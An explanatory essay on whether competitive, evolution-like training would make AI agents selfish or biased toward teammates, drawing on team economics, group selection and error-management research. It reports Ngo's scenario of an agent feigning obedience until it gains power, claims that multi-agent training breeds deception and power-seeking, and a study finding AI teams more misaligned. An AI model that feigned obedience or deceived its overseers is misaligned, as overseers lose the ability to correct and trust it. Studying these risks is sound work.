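# Whether competitive, evolution-like training would make AI systems selfish and biased in the ways that harm human teams

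## The prediction that AI teams will outperform human teams, and the objection from evolution

An AI team is a group of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) working together on one task. The agents may be copies of one model or different models. Some writers expect that once AI agents are about as capable as people, teams of them will work together far better than human teams do. They reason that much of what goes wrong in a human team comes from the members' self-interest and biases, which people have because of an evolutionary history that AI systems do not share. The objection is that developers may train AI systems through competition, which could produce the same traits.

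People often confuse the claim that AI systems would be selfish towards people with the claim that they would be selfish towards their AI teammates. The first is mainly a worry about safety, and the second is about whether the team works. An army can be ruthless to its enemies and loyal within its own ranks, so evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other. In this debate, an agent acts selfishly when it raises its own score, or its own chance of being copied, in a way that leaves others worse off, whatever it intends. A bias is a systematic error of belief or judgement. Someone who insures her house against an unlikely fire is cautious, but she is biased only if she has the odds wrong.

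### The case for AI teams

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys what a mind running on a computer might do better than a human one. It covers uploads, which are human minds copied into software, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which engineers would build and which need not resemble the human mind. Some of the advantages, such as speed, come from hardware. The first advantage relevant to teams is that digital minds can be copied. By the figures Sotala used, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and it usually takes two or three decades before the child can do productive work. Copying a digital mind takes little time and costs only the hardware that runs the copy.

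Sotala pointed out, though, that uploads might co-operate no better than people do now, and that copying might then even be a disadvantage to them. The argument therefore depends on the advantage he called perfect co-operation. He took this problem of co-operation from the economist Mancur Olson, who in 1965 analysed groups that want a public good, meaning something that benefits every member and that the group cannot withhold from anyone. In a large group, one member's contribution makes almost no difference to whether the group gets the good, so each member does better by free riding, which means leaving the work to the rest. Free riding explains why a single large company may pay to lobby for a law that helps its whole industry while the smaller companies pay nothing, and why the industry lobbies less than would be in its interest.

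Sotala describes self-interest as a natural consequence of evolution, since it improves an organism's odds of surviving to breed. Designers might build minds without it, particularly where many copies exist and losing one would not threaten their common purpose. Such minds could share one set of goals, so they would lose nothing to defection and would not need to guard against it. If an upload accepts its own deletion as long as other copies survive, a group of its copies could also behave as a "superorganism" whose members make large sacrifices for the whole.

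Sotala added that copies would misunderstand each other less, because people miscommunicate when they attach the same words to different concepts, and copies start out with the same concepts. He also expected digital minds to avoid many human errors of reasoning. Some of these errors come from shortcuts. When asked how much a company will grow in five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. Other errors come from modeling every other mind as if it were human, which does little harm in a team of humans. The errors that matter most for teamwork come from what he called socially motivated cognition. He drew on a proposal from evolutionary psychology that people evolved to hold beliefs that help them socially, even when the beliefs are false. For example, a person who overrates his own prospects finds it easier to recruit allies.

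Most of these advantages, including perfect co-operation, depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and Sotala called it an open question how far anyone could realise them. The need for minds to be easy to understand and modify has become more important since 2012. An engineer who writes a mind's motives by hand can leave out self-interest, but developers now shape the behaviour of AI systems through training, and the result depends partly on what the training rewards.

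A simpler argument for AI teams is that human groups do things no individual can do alone, such as winning a war or building a large company. Even if a hundred people together achieve only ten times what one of them could, the group is still stronger than the individual, and the same should hold for AI systems at any level of intelligence. A developer could use the computing power for one smarter system instead of more teammates, but training a large model costs far more than running a copy of it, so a developer who has paid for the training can add members cheaply. Many agents can also make more decisions in a second than one agent can. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) expected developers to follow this incentive and connect copies of a trained AGI so that they could share what they learned.

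This argument compares a team with its own members, so it gives no reason to think that an AI team would suffer less than a human team from management overhead, members who pursue their own ends, or outright defection. The prediction that AI teams will outperform human teams must therefore rest either on Sotala's claims about self-interest and bias or on speed, numbers and better communication.

The AI Impacts survey *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, which is incomplete by its own account, collects experiments on how well groups perform. In a 1932 study, four-person groups did much better than individuals on reasoning problems, mostly because they succeeded more often. Part of their advantage came from catching errors. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer had usually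 rejected them. A 1952 study of puzzles like "twenty questions" found that groups beat individuals but that groups of four did no better than pairs. In 2010 Woolley and colleagues found that a group's performance across varied tasks depended more on how well its members could coordinate than on their average or highest intelligence. If that finding carries over to AI, improving the members' ability to co-operate could help a team more than a comparable improvement in each member's own ability. AI Impacts warns that the analogy is limited, since AI systems may work very differently from the human brain.

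Adding more members also improves a team only up to a point. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity, although Einstein did. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, finds hollow the argument that because humans together solve problems no individual could, AI agents would become collectively superintelligent once they socialise. Both doubts would apply even if every agent in the team were perfectly loyal.

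### Why human teams fall short

Social loafing is the tendency of people to work less hard in a group than they would alone. *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined the results of 78 studies and found a moderate effect across many kinds of task. People loafed less when others could identify and judge their individual contributions, and less when they cared about the task or the group. Both findings fit the idea that members weigh their effort against what they personally get from it.

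Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed why dividing the proceeds cleverly does not solve this problem. Suppose that a team shares out everything it produces among its members, and that nobody can observe how hard each one works. For the team as a whole, a member should keep adding effort as long as the extra output is worth more than the burden of producing it. A self-interested member weighs that burden against only his own share of the extra output, so he stops too early unless he receives all of it. For every member to work hard enough, each would have to receive all of any extra output, which is impossible because the team can hand it out only once.

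Suppose each unit of effort adds one unit of output, and an effort of *e* places a burden of *e*²/2 on the member who makes it. The team does best when each member chooses an effort of 1. In a team of ten with equal shares, however, each member keeps only a tenth of what he adds, so he chooses an effort of 0.1. The team's net gain is then 0.95 (output of 1, less a total burden of 0.05), compared with 5 if every member had chosen an effort of 1. Members who cared only about the team's total gain would choose that effort without any supervision, which is the benefit Sotala hoped for from minds with a shared goal. Holmström's own remedy was an outsider who owns the surplus and can withhold it from the whole team when output falls short.

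The model assumes that effort is a burden to the member who makes it but not to the rest of the team. An AI agent does not get tired, so it would free ride in this sense only if something else made effort a burden to it alone, such as a training score that fell whenever it spent time on joint work.

Competition for promotion also causes problems. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, analysed workers whose pay depends on how they rank against colleagues. Such a worker gains as much from lowering a rival's output as from raising his own by the same amount, so large prizes encourage sabotage as well as effort. Lazear used this to explain why firms often keep pay more equal than differences in output would suggest, especially where workers depend on each other. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, studied lobbying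 within firms. Managers need information from employees to decide who gets which post, but the employees have a stake in the decision, so they spend working time trying to look qualified and slanting what they report. A firm may do better to ignore some of the information its employees could provide, because doing so makes lobbying pointless.

Groups can fail without any of this. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, most groups picked the best candidate. In other groups, the members had the same facts between them, but many of the best candidate's merits were known to only one member each, so he looked worse to everyone than he was. Most of these groups chose someone else. Discussion tended to confirm the members' distorted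 first impressions.

Nobody in that experiment stood to gain from hiding anything. Some of the failure follows from probability alone. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up about 76 per cent of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30 per cent of the time. Stasser and Titus also attributed part of the failure to bias, arguing that people favour facts that support the choice they already prefer.

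Human teams lose performance to self-interest, bias and ordinary limits on communication and attention. Free riding, lobbying and sabotage come from self-interest, because a member with perfectly accurate beliefs would still find them worthwhile. Overconfidence and the defence of a first impression are biases, and they can damage a team even when all its members want the same result. Limits on communication and attention would remain even if every member were loyal and unbiased. If an AI team overlooks a fact that one of its agents knows, for example, that alone is not evidence of selfishness. The objection from evolution does not cover these limits, because it concerns only self-interest and bias.

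### The objection in four premises

The objection starts from a point Sotala made himself, that self-interest comes from evolution. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whether to fear an AI system depends crucially on whether it evolved by natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Ngo (2021), in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, came closer to the full objection. He suggested that deception, manipulation and hunger for power plausibly developed in humans through competition with other humans, and that training many AI agents together could therefore be one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI. He offered this as a claim worth investigating and did not endorse every claim on his list. He was also concerned with danger to people, so turning his claim into an objection to the prediction about teams requires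 two more steps, the third and fourth below.

1. Competition among the ancestors of present-day humans selected for selfishness and bias.
2. Developers will produce advanced AI by a process that resembles this competition in the relevant respects.
3. The resulting traits will appear in the way AI systems treat their AI teammates, and not only in the way they treat people.
4. The traits will be strong enough to spoil teamwork.

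Few writers dispute that evolution contributed to human selfishness, but it also produced a great deal of co-operation. *The Selfish Machine* allows that altruism can evolve through kin selection (helping relatives who carry the same genes) and reciprocity (helping those who return the favour). Ngo attributes the development of language to the usefulness of co-operation. If AI training closely resembled human evolution, we would expect it to produce both selfishness and co-operation, so anyone making the objection needs a reason to think that selfishness would dominate.

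An AI system could protect itself even without an evolved drive to do so. Sotala cites an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that almost any intelligent agent has reason to preserve itself, because it can work towards its goals only while it exists. This motive is weaker among copies with a common goal, since the others can continue the work if one stops.

The main methods of training AI systems differ a good deal in how closely they resemble evolution, so whether developers will use a "relevantly similar" process depends on which methods they choose.

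- Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that most reduces its error. Developers use it to teach language models to predict text, and nothing in that calculation requires one model to do better than another.
- Reinforcement learning makes actions likelier when reward followed them. The reward can depend on an agent's own result, on its lead over other agents or on the result of a whole team, so the method may or may not involve competition.
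- Evolutionary training generates variants of a system, scores them and copies the best, without computing a gradient through the model. It is the closest of these methods to natural selection, because variants that score badly leave no copies.

Developers can make training competitive through how they score it. In self-play, which was used for the Go program AlphaGo, a system improves by playing against versions of itself, so its opponent is always at about the right level. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo (2020) imagined a richer version in which agents in a simulated world earn reward for gathering virtual food and so compete with each other. They might learn to form coalitions or invent ways to communicate, skills that would interest the developer far more than the food. They might also develop a lasting motive to gather resources, because resources had been useful in nearly every situation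 they met.

Ngo then supposed that a developer briefly retrains such an agent to run a company. The agent could drop its old motive, or it could keep the motive and work out that feigning obedience until it has more power would best serve it. He thought the second outcome more likely because it takes only one further inference, while the first requires removing a goal that long training had reinforced. This argument rests on a thought experiment, and it depends on the long competitive phase coming first and the work people want coming late.

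Selection may also act on finished systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announces a study of the risks from systems of many agents, lists selection pressures among seven risk factors. According to the report, competition, the repeated release of new versions and learning that continues after release could all favour undesirable behaviour. Firms that keep whichever systems sell would exert such a pressure even if no AI system had competed against another in training.

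Whether AI systems that are selfish towards people would also be selfish towards their teammates receives much less attention. In the comments on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, one reader remarked that honesty and deception arose in humans through the same evolutionary process. Another answered that honesty evolved because groups found ways to make lying disadvantageous. The second reader expected that, without selection between groups, deception would win out when AI systems deal with humans and, by default, when they deal with each other. The first thought that training with many agents might create such a pressure for honesty, and later asked whether AI systems might then evolve to be honest only with other AIs. That would be bad for people but would greatly help AI systems work as a team.

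A comment on *AI and Evolution*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, gives a reason to expect it. Selfish agents do better than altruists within a mixed group, but a group of altruists can outcompete a group of selfish agents if the altruists can recognise one another and keep selfish agents out. AI systems might do this better than animals if they can inspect each other's source code. The reasoning is sound if reading an agent's code reveals how it will behave, but that is doubtful for systems whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

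Training can also set agents directly against each other. In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo proposed rewarding simulated agents for obeying human instructions. A commenter replied that in a population which obeys a voice from the sky, an agent could benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The others would then come under pressure to distrust any instruction that did not look exactly right. Both the exploitation and the distrust would harm a team.

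Some recent evidence suggests that AI teams can work well together without behaving well towards people. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI models with single models on 12 tasks, set in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams produced more useful solutions than the single models but were also more misaligned, meaning that they departed further from the conduct people intend. Competition between agents had not produced these models, so the experiment does not show what effect such competition would have.

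People are selfish and biased, yet the groups in AI Impacts' survey still mostly outperformed individuals, so teams can tolerate some degree of these traits. Selfishness does more harm in Holmström's model. With the costs assumed earlier, one person working alone produces a net gain of 0.5, while ten free riders produce 0.95 in total, or 0.095 each, so every member would do better working alone. The example leaves out whatever a team can do that separate individuals cannot, and a real team would need that extra to make up the loss. The selfish team's net gain stays below 1 however many members join, while the gain of a team with a shared goal grows in proportion to its size. A prediction that relies on running thousands of copies at once is therefore more exposed to free riding than one about three or four agents. An AI team with all the human vices could still beat a human team by working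 faster, in which case the objection would remove only one of the advantages Sotala describes.

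## Selfishness and the level at which selection acts

The objection's first premise is that competition among our ancestors selected for selfishness and bias. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the more general claim that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He allows that it sometimes produces co-operation, as in ants, but argues that AI development will not be such a case. Whether he is right depends on what makes ants different, which is largely a matter of whether individuals compete mainly with members of their own group or whole groups compete with each other.

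### Behaviour, motives and genes

A tall tree takes light from its neighbours by shading them. This counts as selfish behaviour even though a tree has no motives. A person can help a colleague for purely selfish reasons, such as wanting his support for a promotion. Natural selection acts on motives only through the behaviour they cause, because only behaviour affects how many offspring an organism leaves. Motives still matter to a team because they affect what happens when circumstances change, so the person who helped her colleague may stop once she is promoted.

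Richard Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" uses "selfish" in another sense. A gene spreads if its effects lead to more copies of it, whichever bodies carry those copies. When a honeybee stings an intruder and dies, the genes behind her behaviour can still spread, because the relatives she protected carry them too. A "selfish" gene can therefore produce a self-sacrificing animal, so competition between genes does not show that animals or people behave selfishly.

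### When helping others spreads

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others will spread. If the helper has *c* fewer offspring as a result and the recipient has *b* more, helping evolves when *rb* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule, and *r* is relatedness, or how much more likely than chance the recipient is to carry the same gene. It is 1 for clones, ½ for full siblings and ¼ for half-siblings. A bird that gives up one chick so that her sister can raise three more therefore meets the condition if they are full sisters (½ × 3 > 1) but not if they are half-sisters (¼ × 3 < 1).

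Relatedness does not have to come from family ties. It is above zero whenever helpers end up with other helpers more often than chance would bring them together. In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that makes it possible to follow the same process group by group. For groups of equal size it can be written as:

*W̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*W*, *p*) + E(*W* Δ*p*)

Here *p* is the share of co-operators in a group and *W* is the average fitness of its members. A bar marks an average over all groups, and Δ marks the change over one generation. The first term on the right is the change due to selection between groups, which is positive when groups with more co-operators leave more offspring. The second term is the average change inside the groups, with more weight on groups that leave more offspring.

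Suppose that there are two groups of ten, one with eight co-operators and the other with two. Everyone's fitness is 10 plus 5 times the group's share of co-operators, and each co-operator pays a cost of 1. The rest are free riders. If fitness is the number of offspring and offspring resemble their parents, one generation looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-operators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
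| Offspring of each co-operator | 13 | 10 | |
| Offspring of each free rider | 14 | 11 | |
| Co-operators among the offspring | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) | 124 of 240 (51.7%) |

The co-operators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group with more of them leaves more offspring. In Price's equation, the change between groups adds 3.0 percentage points to their overall share and the change within groups subtracts 1.3, for a net gain of 1.7. If both groups had started with five co-operators, selection would have had no difference between the groups to act on, and the overall share would have fallen from 50% to 47.9%.

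Hamilton's rule gives the same answers. Co-operators in this example live in groups where, on average, 68 per cent of members are co-operators (each counts itself, since it shares in what it contributes). Free riders live in groups where the average is 32 per cent, and the difference of 0.36 is the relatedness. Each co-operator gives up 1 and adds 5 to the group in total, and 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is more than 1. If the groups had started with seven and three co-operators, relatedness would have been only 0.16. Since 0.16 × 5 = 0.8, which is less than 1, the co-operators' share would have fallen to 49.6 per cent.

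The gain lasts only if each new generation again forms unequal groups. If the two groups stayed apart, the share of co-operators would keep falling in each until free riders dominated both. If all the offspring mixed and formed new groups of ten at random, relatedness would average only about 0.1, and the share of co-operators would fall at once.

### Colonies, bodies and tumours

Ants in a colony are closely related because the colony is usually one family. Most workers leave few or no offspring, so their genes spread mainly through the queen's offspring, and a worker that weakened the colony would gain little from it. In ants, bees and wasps, full sisters are unusually closely related (¾) because their father has only one set of chromosomes to pass on. Termites form similar colonies without this genetic system, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

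Relatedness alone is not always enough to prevent selfishness. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are only half-sisters, and a worker could gain by laying eggs of her own. Other workers police this by eating most of those eggs, so a worker gains little from selfishness, whatever her inclinations.

The cells of a body co-operate more closely still. They all descend from one fertilised egg, so they start out as clones with a relatedness of 1. (Copies of an AI model would also have a relatedness of 1 for as long as they remained identical.) A liver cell's genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm.

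Cancer is the exception because cells mutate. Selection within the body then favours cells that divide faster, even though they harm the body, for as long as the patient lives. The tumour dies with the body, with rare exceptions such as the contagious tumours of Tasmanian devils. Selection between bodies has favoured defences against cancer, including genes that stop damaged cells from dividing. Even a group that starts as perfect copies can therefore stop co-operating if its members change and then compete.

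### Muir's hens

A poultry breeder can choose the level at which selection acts. Laying hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began breeding White Leghorn hens that could live together without such pecking, and he reported the results in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996). He caged hens that had the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. He also maintained an unselected line for comparison, with one bird to a cage.

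| Selected line, over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

By the sixth generation, hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens living alone, whose mortality was 9.1%. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose by 160%, but that measure depends on how long hens survive as well as how often they lay. Survival time doubled, while the rate of laying rose by a little under a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

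Since the unselected hens lived alone, they cannot show whether conditions in the shared cages also improved over those years. A side-by-side trial supports Muir's explanation. In 1994 he told The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* that he had put 12 commercial birds and 12 of his own in cages without trimming their beaks. After about 30 weeks, 40 per cent of the commercial birds had died, against 4 per cent of his. (He must have used more than one cage of each, because a single death among 12 birds would already be 8 per cent.)

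A different account of the experiment is better known. In Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson describes two parallel experiments, one in which Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage and another in which he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages. The first supposedly produced hens so violent that only three of the nine in a cage survived, because the best layer in each cage had been the worst bully. National Geographic's *The problem with superchickens* also describes Muir breeding together the hens that laid the most eggs.

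The 1996 experiment had no such line, since its comparison birds were unselected. In his interview with Wilson, Muir said one reason breeders did not work that way was that nobody can tell which hen in a shared cage laid an egg. Egg companies that wanted records for each hen therefore tested their hens in single cages and later put the birds they had bred into shared ones.

A hen tested alone cannot raise her score by bullying, so rewards for bullying cannot be what made these commercial birds violent. More likely, some of the genes that raise a hen's own output also make her aggressive, and a breeder who tests hens alone never sees the damage. Similarly, a developer who tests each AI agent on its own could pick agents that work badly together, even though no agent ever gained from harming another.

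Muir also objected to how people use the word "superchicken". The businesswoman Margaret Heffernan made it famous in a talk about picking star employees, but Muir told the magazine Purdue Alumnus that she had applied the word to the wrong hens. He thought the super birds were the breed "where everyone gets along".

*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes the earlier hen work as a direct comparison of individual and group selection from the same base population, in which individual selection made survival worse. The 1996 experiment did not have that design, so the claim that individual selection reduced survival needs support from other evidence.

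### What the quail add

Much of that support comes from quail. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an experiment in which breeders selected two lines for weight. In one line they considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own growth, and in the other they also considered the effect on its cage mates. After 23 cycles the second line had gained about half a gram per hatch, while the first had gained nothing and its mortality had risen.

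In the 2013 experiment, Muir and colleagues compared two lines of birds that differed only in how they were housed. The 16 birds in each cage all had the same father in one line and different fathers in the other. In both lines, the researchers chose breeding birds by a standard statistical method, which estimates the value of a bird's genes from its own weight and its relatives' weights. When relatives share a cage, a fight that harms several of them lowers the estimate for the whole family, so the method partly selects between groups. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per cycle in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones, and mortality was 6.6 and 8.5 per cent respectively.

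Their measurements also show why breeders overlook these effects. Genetic differences in how much a quail affected its own weight had a variance of 24.60, while differences in how much it affected any one cage mate had a variance of only 1.04. But each bird had 15 cage mates, and an effect 15 times as large has 225 times the variance. The variance of a bird's total effect on its cage mates was therefore 234, more than nine times the variance of its effect on itself. By their calculations, breeders could get nearly the best possible results by basing only 20 per cent of the selection criterion on the group's performance.

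Selecting the best individuals does not always backfire. Breeders have long raised crop and milk yields by methods that mostly ignore effects on neighbours, and hens in a small cage can hurt each other unusually easily. Group-based selection has also had weaker results than Muir's. In a later experiment on laying hens, choosing birds by how their siblings fared in family groups reduced mortality in the first generation but had no significant effect in the second.

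Writers have compared the hens to the staff of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron ranked its employees every year, dismissed the bottom tenth and gave large rewards to the top performers. This system selects within a group, since those who remain have outscored their colleagues. It also works much faster than breeding, because employees who expect to be ranked can start undermining each other at once, as Lazear's analysis of pay by rank predicts. But Enron's fall is poor evidence that ranking ruins companies, because accounting fraud played a large part in it.

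### Beetles, and what a group's score rewards

An experiment on flour beetles shows that selection between groups does not guarantee that members will treat each other well. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred from whole beetle populations, choosing the largest populations in one treatment and the smallest in another. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that populations became larger in the first treatment and smaller in the second, even though Wade had put the groups together at random. Selection on individuals had no such effect.

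When Wade selected beetle populations for small size, the beetles evolved to eat more of each other's eggs and young, among other changes. This cannibalism kept the populations small, which was all that Wade had selected for. One might have expected the beetles to evolve restraint instead, with each laying fewer eggs to spare the group.

Selection on individuals can produce cannibalism too. For his doctoral thesis, Muir selected flour beetles that could survive in a group on very little food. As he told Prosocial World, the beetles evolved to grow faster, so that they could turn into pupae first and then eat the slower ones. Cannibalism benefited the individual in Muir's beetles, while in Wade's it helped the group meet the breeder's target. A developer who scores AI agents as a team would remove the individual's incentive to harm its teammates, but could still reward such harm by choosing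 the wrong team score.

### The dispute over group selection

Biologists disagree about how much selection between groups matters in nature. In 1962 V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their breeding for the good of the group. Critics such as George Williams and John Maynard Smith pointed out that an animal that bred as fast as it could would leave more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so the restraint would disappear. Selection between groups can overcome this, but Muir and colleagues write that it works best under demanding conditions, when groups are small, their members are closely related, migrants are rare and groups that fail die out completely. They write that most biologists think this combination is too rare to explain much co-operation.

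Wilson defends group selection in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*. He cites a review by Charles Goodnight and Lori Stevens, which found that selection between groups had worked in every laboratory experiment, even where selection within groups opposed it. Wilson also ran an experiment with William Swenson in which they grew plants in pots of sterilised soil, adding a little soil from one well-blended source so that every pot began with nearly the same microbes. They used soil from under the largest plants to start new pots, and kept a separate line using soil from under the smallest. The two lines diverged over several rounds, so groups can come to differ in ways that they pass on, even when they start out almost identical.

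These results show that group selection can work, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. Wilson argues that groups in such experiments form much as they would in nature. That claim is hard to accept in the case of the hens, because Muir told Wilson that breeding them had let him control the size and membership of each group, keep out migrants and decide which birds mated. The critics doubt that those conditions are common in nature.

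Another part of the dispute is about how to describe the same events. In the example of the two groups, Price's equation and Hamilton's rule gave the same result, so one biologist could credit selection between groups and another could credit relatedness without disagreeing about any fact. Wilson rejects the suggestion that the hen results were "really" kin selection, arguing that the hens were siblings under both of Muir's methods. But the 1996 experiment selected only one line, so it cannot support that reply. Wilson also says that housing siblings together increased the variation between cages on which selection could act, and a supporter of kin selection would say the same. In the quail experiment, keeping relatives together made the response in weight ten times as large.

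A developer who decides which AI systems to copy can choose to keep the best agents or the best teams, much as Muir could and a wild population cannot. The argument about AI teams therefore does not depend on who is right about the level at which selection acts in nature.

### Co-operation without kinship

Unrelated individuals can also co-operate if they meet repeatedly, which Robert Trivers described as reciprocal altruism in 1971. Suppose two animals can each do the other a favour in every round. A favour takes *c* from the giver and gives *b* to the receiver, and after each round there is a probability *w* that they meet again. If one animal helps only as long as the other does, a partner who always helps can expect a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A partner who never helps gets *b* once and nothing after that. Helping yields more when *w* is greater than *c*/*b*. If *b* is three times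 *c*, the two need more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again after each round.

Reputation can have a similar effect, because an animal that refuses to help one partner may lose the help of others who learn of it. Both mechanisms fail when animals cannot recognise cheats, and reciprocity also weakens when partners know they are about to part. Reciprocity is also hard to start, because a single reciprocator among animals that never help will waste a favour on each new partner. Reciprocators need to meet one another often enough to recover those losses.

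Reciprocity can evolve without competition between groups, so selection between individuals does not always favour selfishness. It favours selfishness when an individual can gain by harming others in its group and neither relatedness, policing nor reciprocity offsets that gain.

### Competition within groups and between them

Competition between Muir's cages was fierce, since a family that did badly left no descendants in the selected line, yet it produced birds that mostly left each other alone. So competition by itself does not produce selfishness. Human ancestors probably competed for status and mates within their groups and for land and food between groups, and they also remembered favours for a long time. The first premise is therefore true only in a weaker form: evolution gave people selfish tendencies along with others that restrain them.

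Hendrycks bases his prediction on competition among corporations and militaries, and he argues that a selfish species usually has an advantage over one that is altruistic towards other species. Both points concern how AI systems would treat people, and they don't show that the systems would undermine each other. A company that kept whichever team of agents did best would be selecting as Muir did with his cages, and could end up with agents that were loyal to their teammates and ruthless towards everyone else. If it instead kept the highest-scoring agent from each team, it would be using the method in Wilson's retelling, and an agent could gain by holding its teammates back.

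Loyalty bred in this way may not last once the group mixes with outsiders. Muir told Prosocial World that Newsham Hybrids, a pig-breeding company, used group selection and saw rapid improvements in the animals' welfare. New owners later got rid of those lines, calling the pigs "a bunch of pacifists" because other pigs beat them up whenever farmers mixed the two. In a team of AI agents from several developers, the most co-operative agents could be mistreated in a similar way.

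## Bias and the conditions under which selection favours it

The objection's first premise covers bias as well as selfishness. A false belief, like a selfish motive, can spread if it happens to make an animal act in a way that leaves more offspring. Selection for bias is more surprising than selection for selfishness, since an animal with false beliefs about its surroundings ought to do worse than one with accurate beliefs. The conditions that favour a bias differ from one bias to another, and an AI system might meet some but not others.

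### Cheap errors and expensive ones

An animal that sees something long and thin in the grass can mistakenly run from a stick, which wastes a little energy, or mistakenly ignore a snake. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20. If the probability of a snake is *p*, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from running and 20*p* from staying put. Running is better whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so an animal that makes the best choice every time may still run from many sticks for every snake.

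The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss used this reasoning in 2000 to explain some human biases, and called it error management theory. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, extended it to many more. They expect a bias wherever people had to make uncertain judgements that recurred over evolutionary time and affected fitness, and one kind of mistake reliably did more harm than the other. For example, people hear an approaching sound as closer than a receding one at the same distance, and it is safer to be ready too early than too late. Selection can also favour optimism. If failed attempts do little harm and success brings a large benefit, someone who overrates his chances will do better than someone who underrates them.

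McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, replied that none of this behaviour requires a false belief. An animal that correctly puts the chance of a snake at 6 per cent, and knows how harmful each mistake would be, will run. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, give the example of a bet that pays $10,000 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise loses $1. Someone who understands the odds will accept it and usually lose. Haselton and Nettle count people as believing something if they behave or reason as if it were true. This blurs the difference between belief and behaviour, since anyone who buys fire insurance would then count as believing that her house will burn down.

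A biased belief therefore needs a further cause. McKay and Efferson suggest that something must stop the animal from forming accurate beliefs, such as the burden of the brain tissue this would take. Johnson (2013) also defends error management by appealing to the limits of human cognition. A limit on how an animal makes decisions could have the same effect. If it could only follow the rule "run if a snake is more likely than not", selection could improve its behaviour only by distorting its beliefs until a 1 in 21 chance seemed like an even one. The animal would then carry the same false belief into other decisions, where it could do harm because mistakes had different consequences.

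It is hard to tell from behaviour whether people have such false beliefs. In an experiment by Wilke and Barrett, people searched for items such as fruit in a computer game and predicted whether the next attempt would succeed. They expected successes to come in streaks, although the sequence was equivalent to coin tosses. Wrongly predicting success and wrongly predicting failure were equally bad for the player, so avoiding the worse mistake could not explain their guesses. But McKay and Efferson point out that no way of guessing coin tosses is better than any other, so even a player who knew there were no streaks had no reason to guess differently.

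Efferson and colleagues modelled agents that learn from private signals and from each other's choices. Some agents misread the signals in favour of one conclusion, but their beliefs still tended to move towards the truth unless this bias was strong. In an accompanying experiment, the researchers tried to trigger a suspected bias towards seeing intention behind events. They detected no effect on people's choices, although the difference in costs between errors did affect those choices.

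The same uncertainty would arise with AI systems. A developer who trains a system to avoid serious mistakes might not be able to tell from its actions whether it overestimates small probabilities or estimates them accurately and acts on them anyway.

A cautious policy based on accurate beliefs can still harm a team if the other members treat a cautious choice as evidence of danger. Suppose there is no danger and each of 20 agents independently has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm. If everyone follows any alarm, the team will react 64 per cent of the time.

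In *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, Tump, Wolf and colleagues (2022) evolved simulated agents over 1,000 generations. Each agent had to decide whether a danger was present. It began with noisy information of its own and could wait to see what others in its group chose. When the penalty for missing a danger was four times the penalty for a false alarm, agents that worked alone evolved a bias towards choosing "danger".

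In groups, the result depended on how the researchers scored the agents. When each agent received its group's average payoff, agents in large groups evolved no such leaning, because a small leaning spread quickly as agents copied whoever decided first. When each agent received only its own payoff, agents evolved a stronger leaning and waited longer before deciding. This protected each agent from heavily penalised misses but gave the others worse information, so large groups did substantially worse. Competition therefore produced a harmful leaning even though no agent gained from its groupmates' mistakes.

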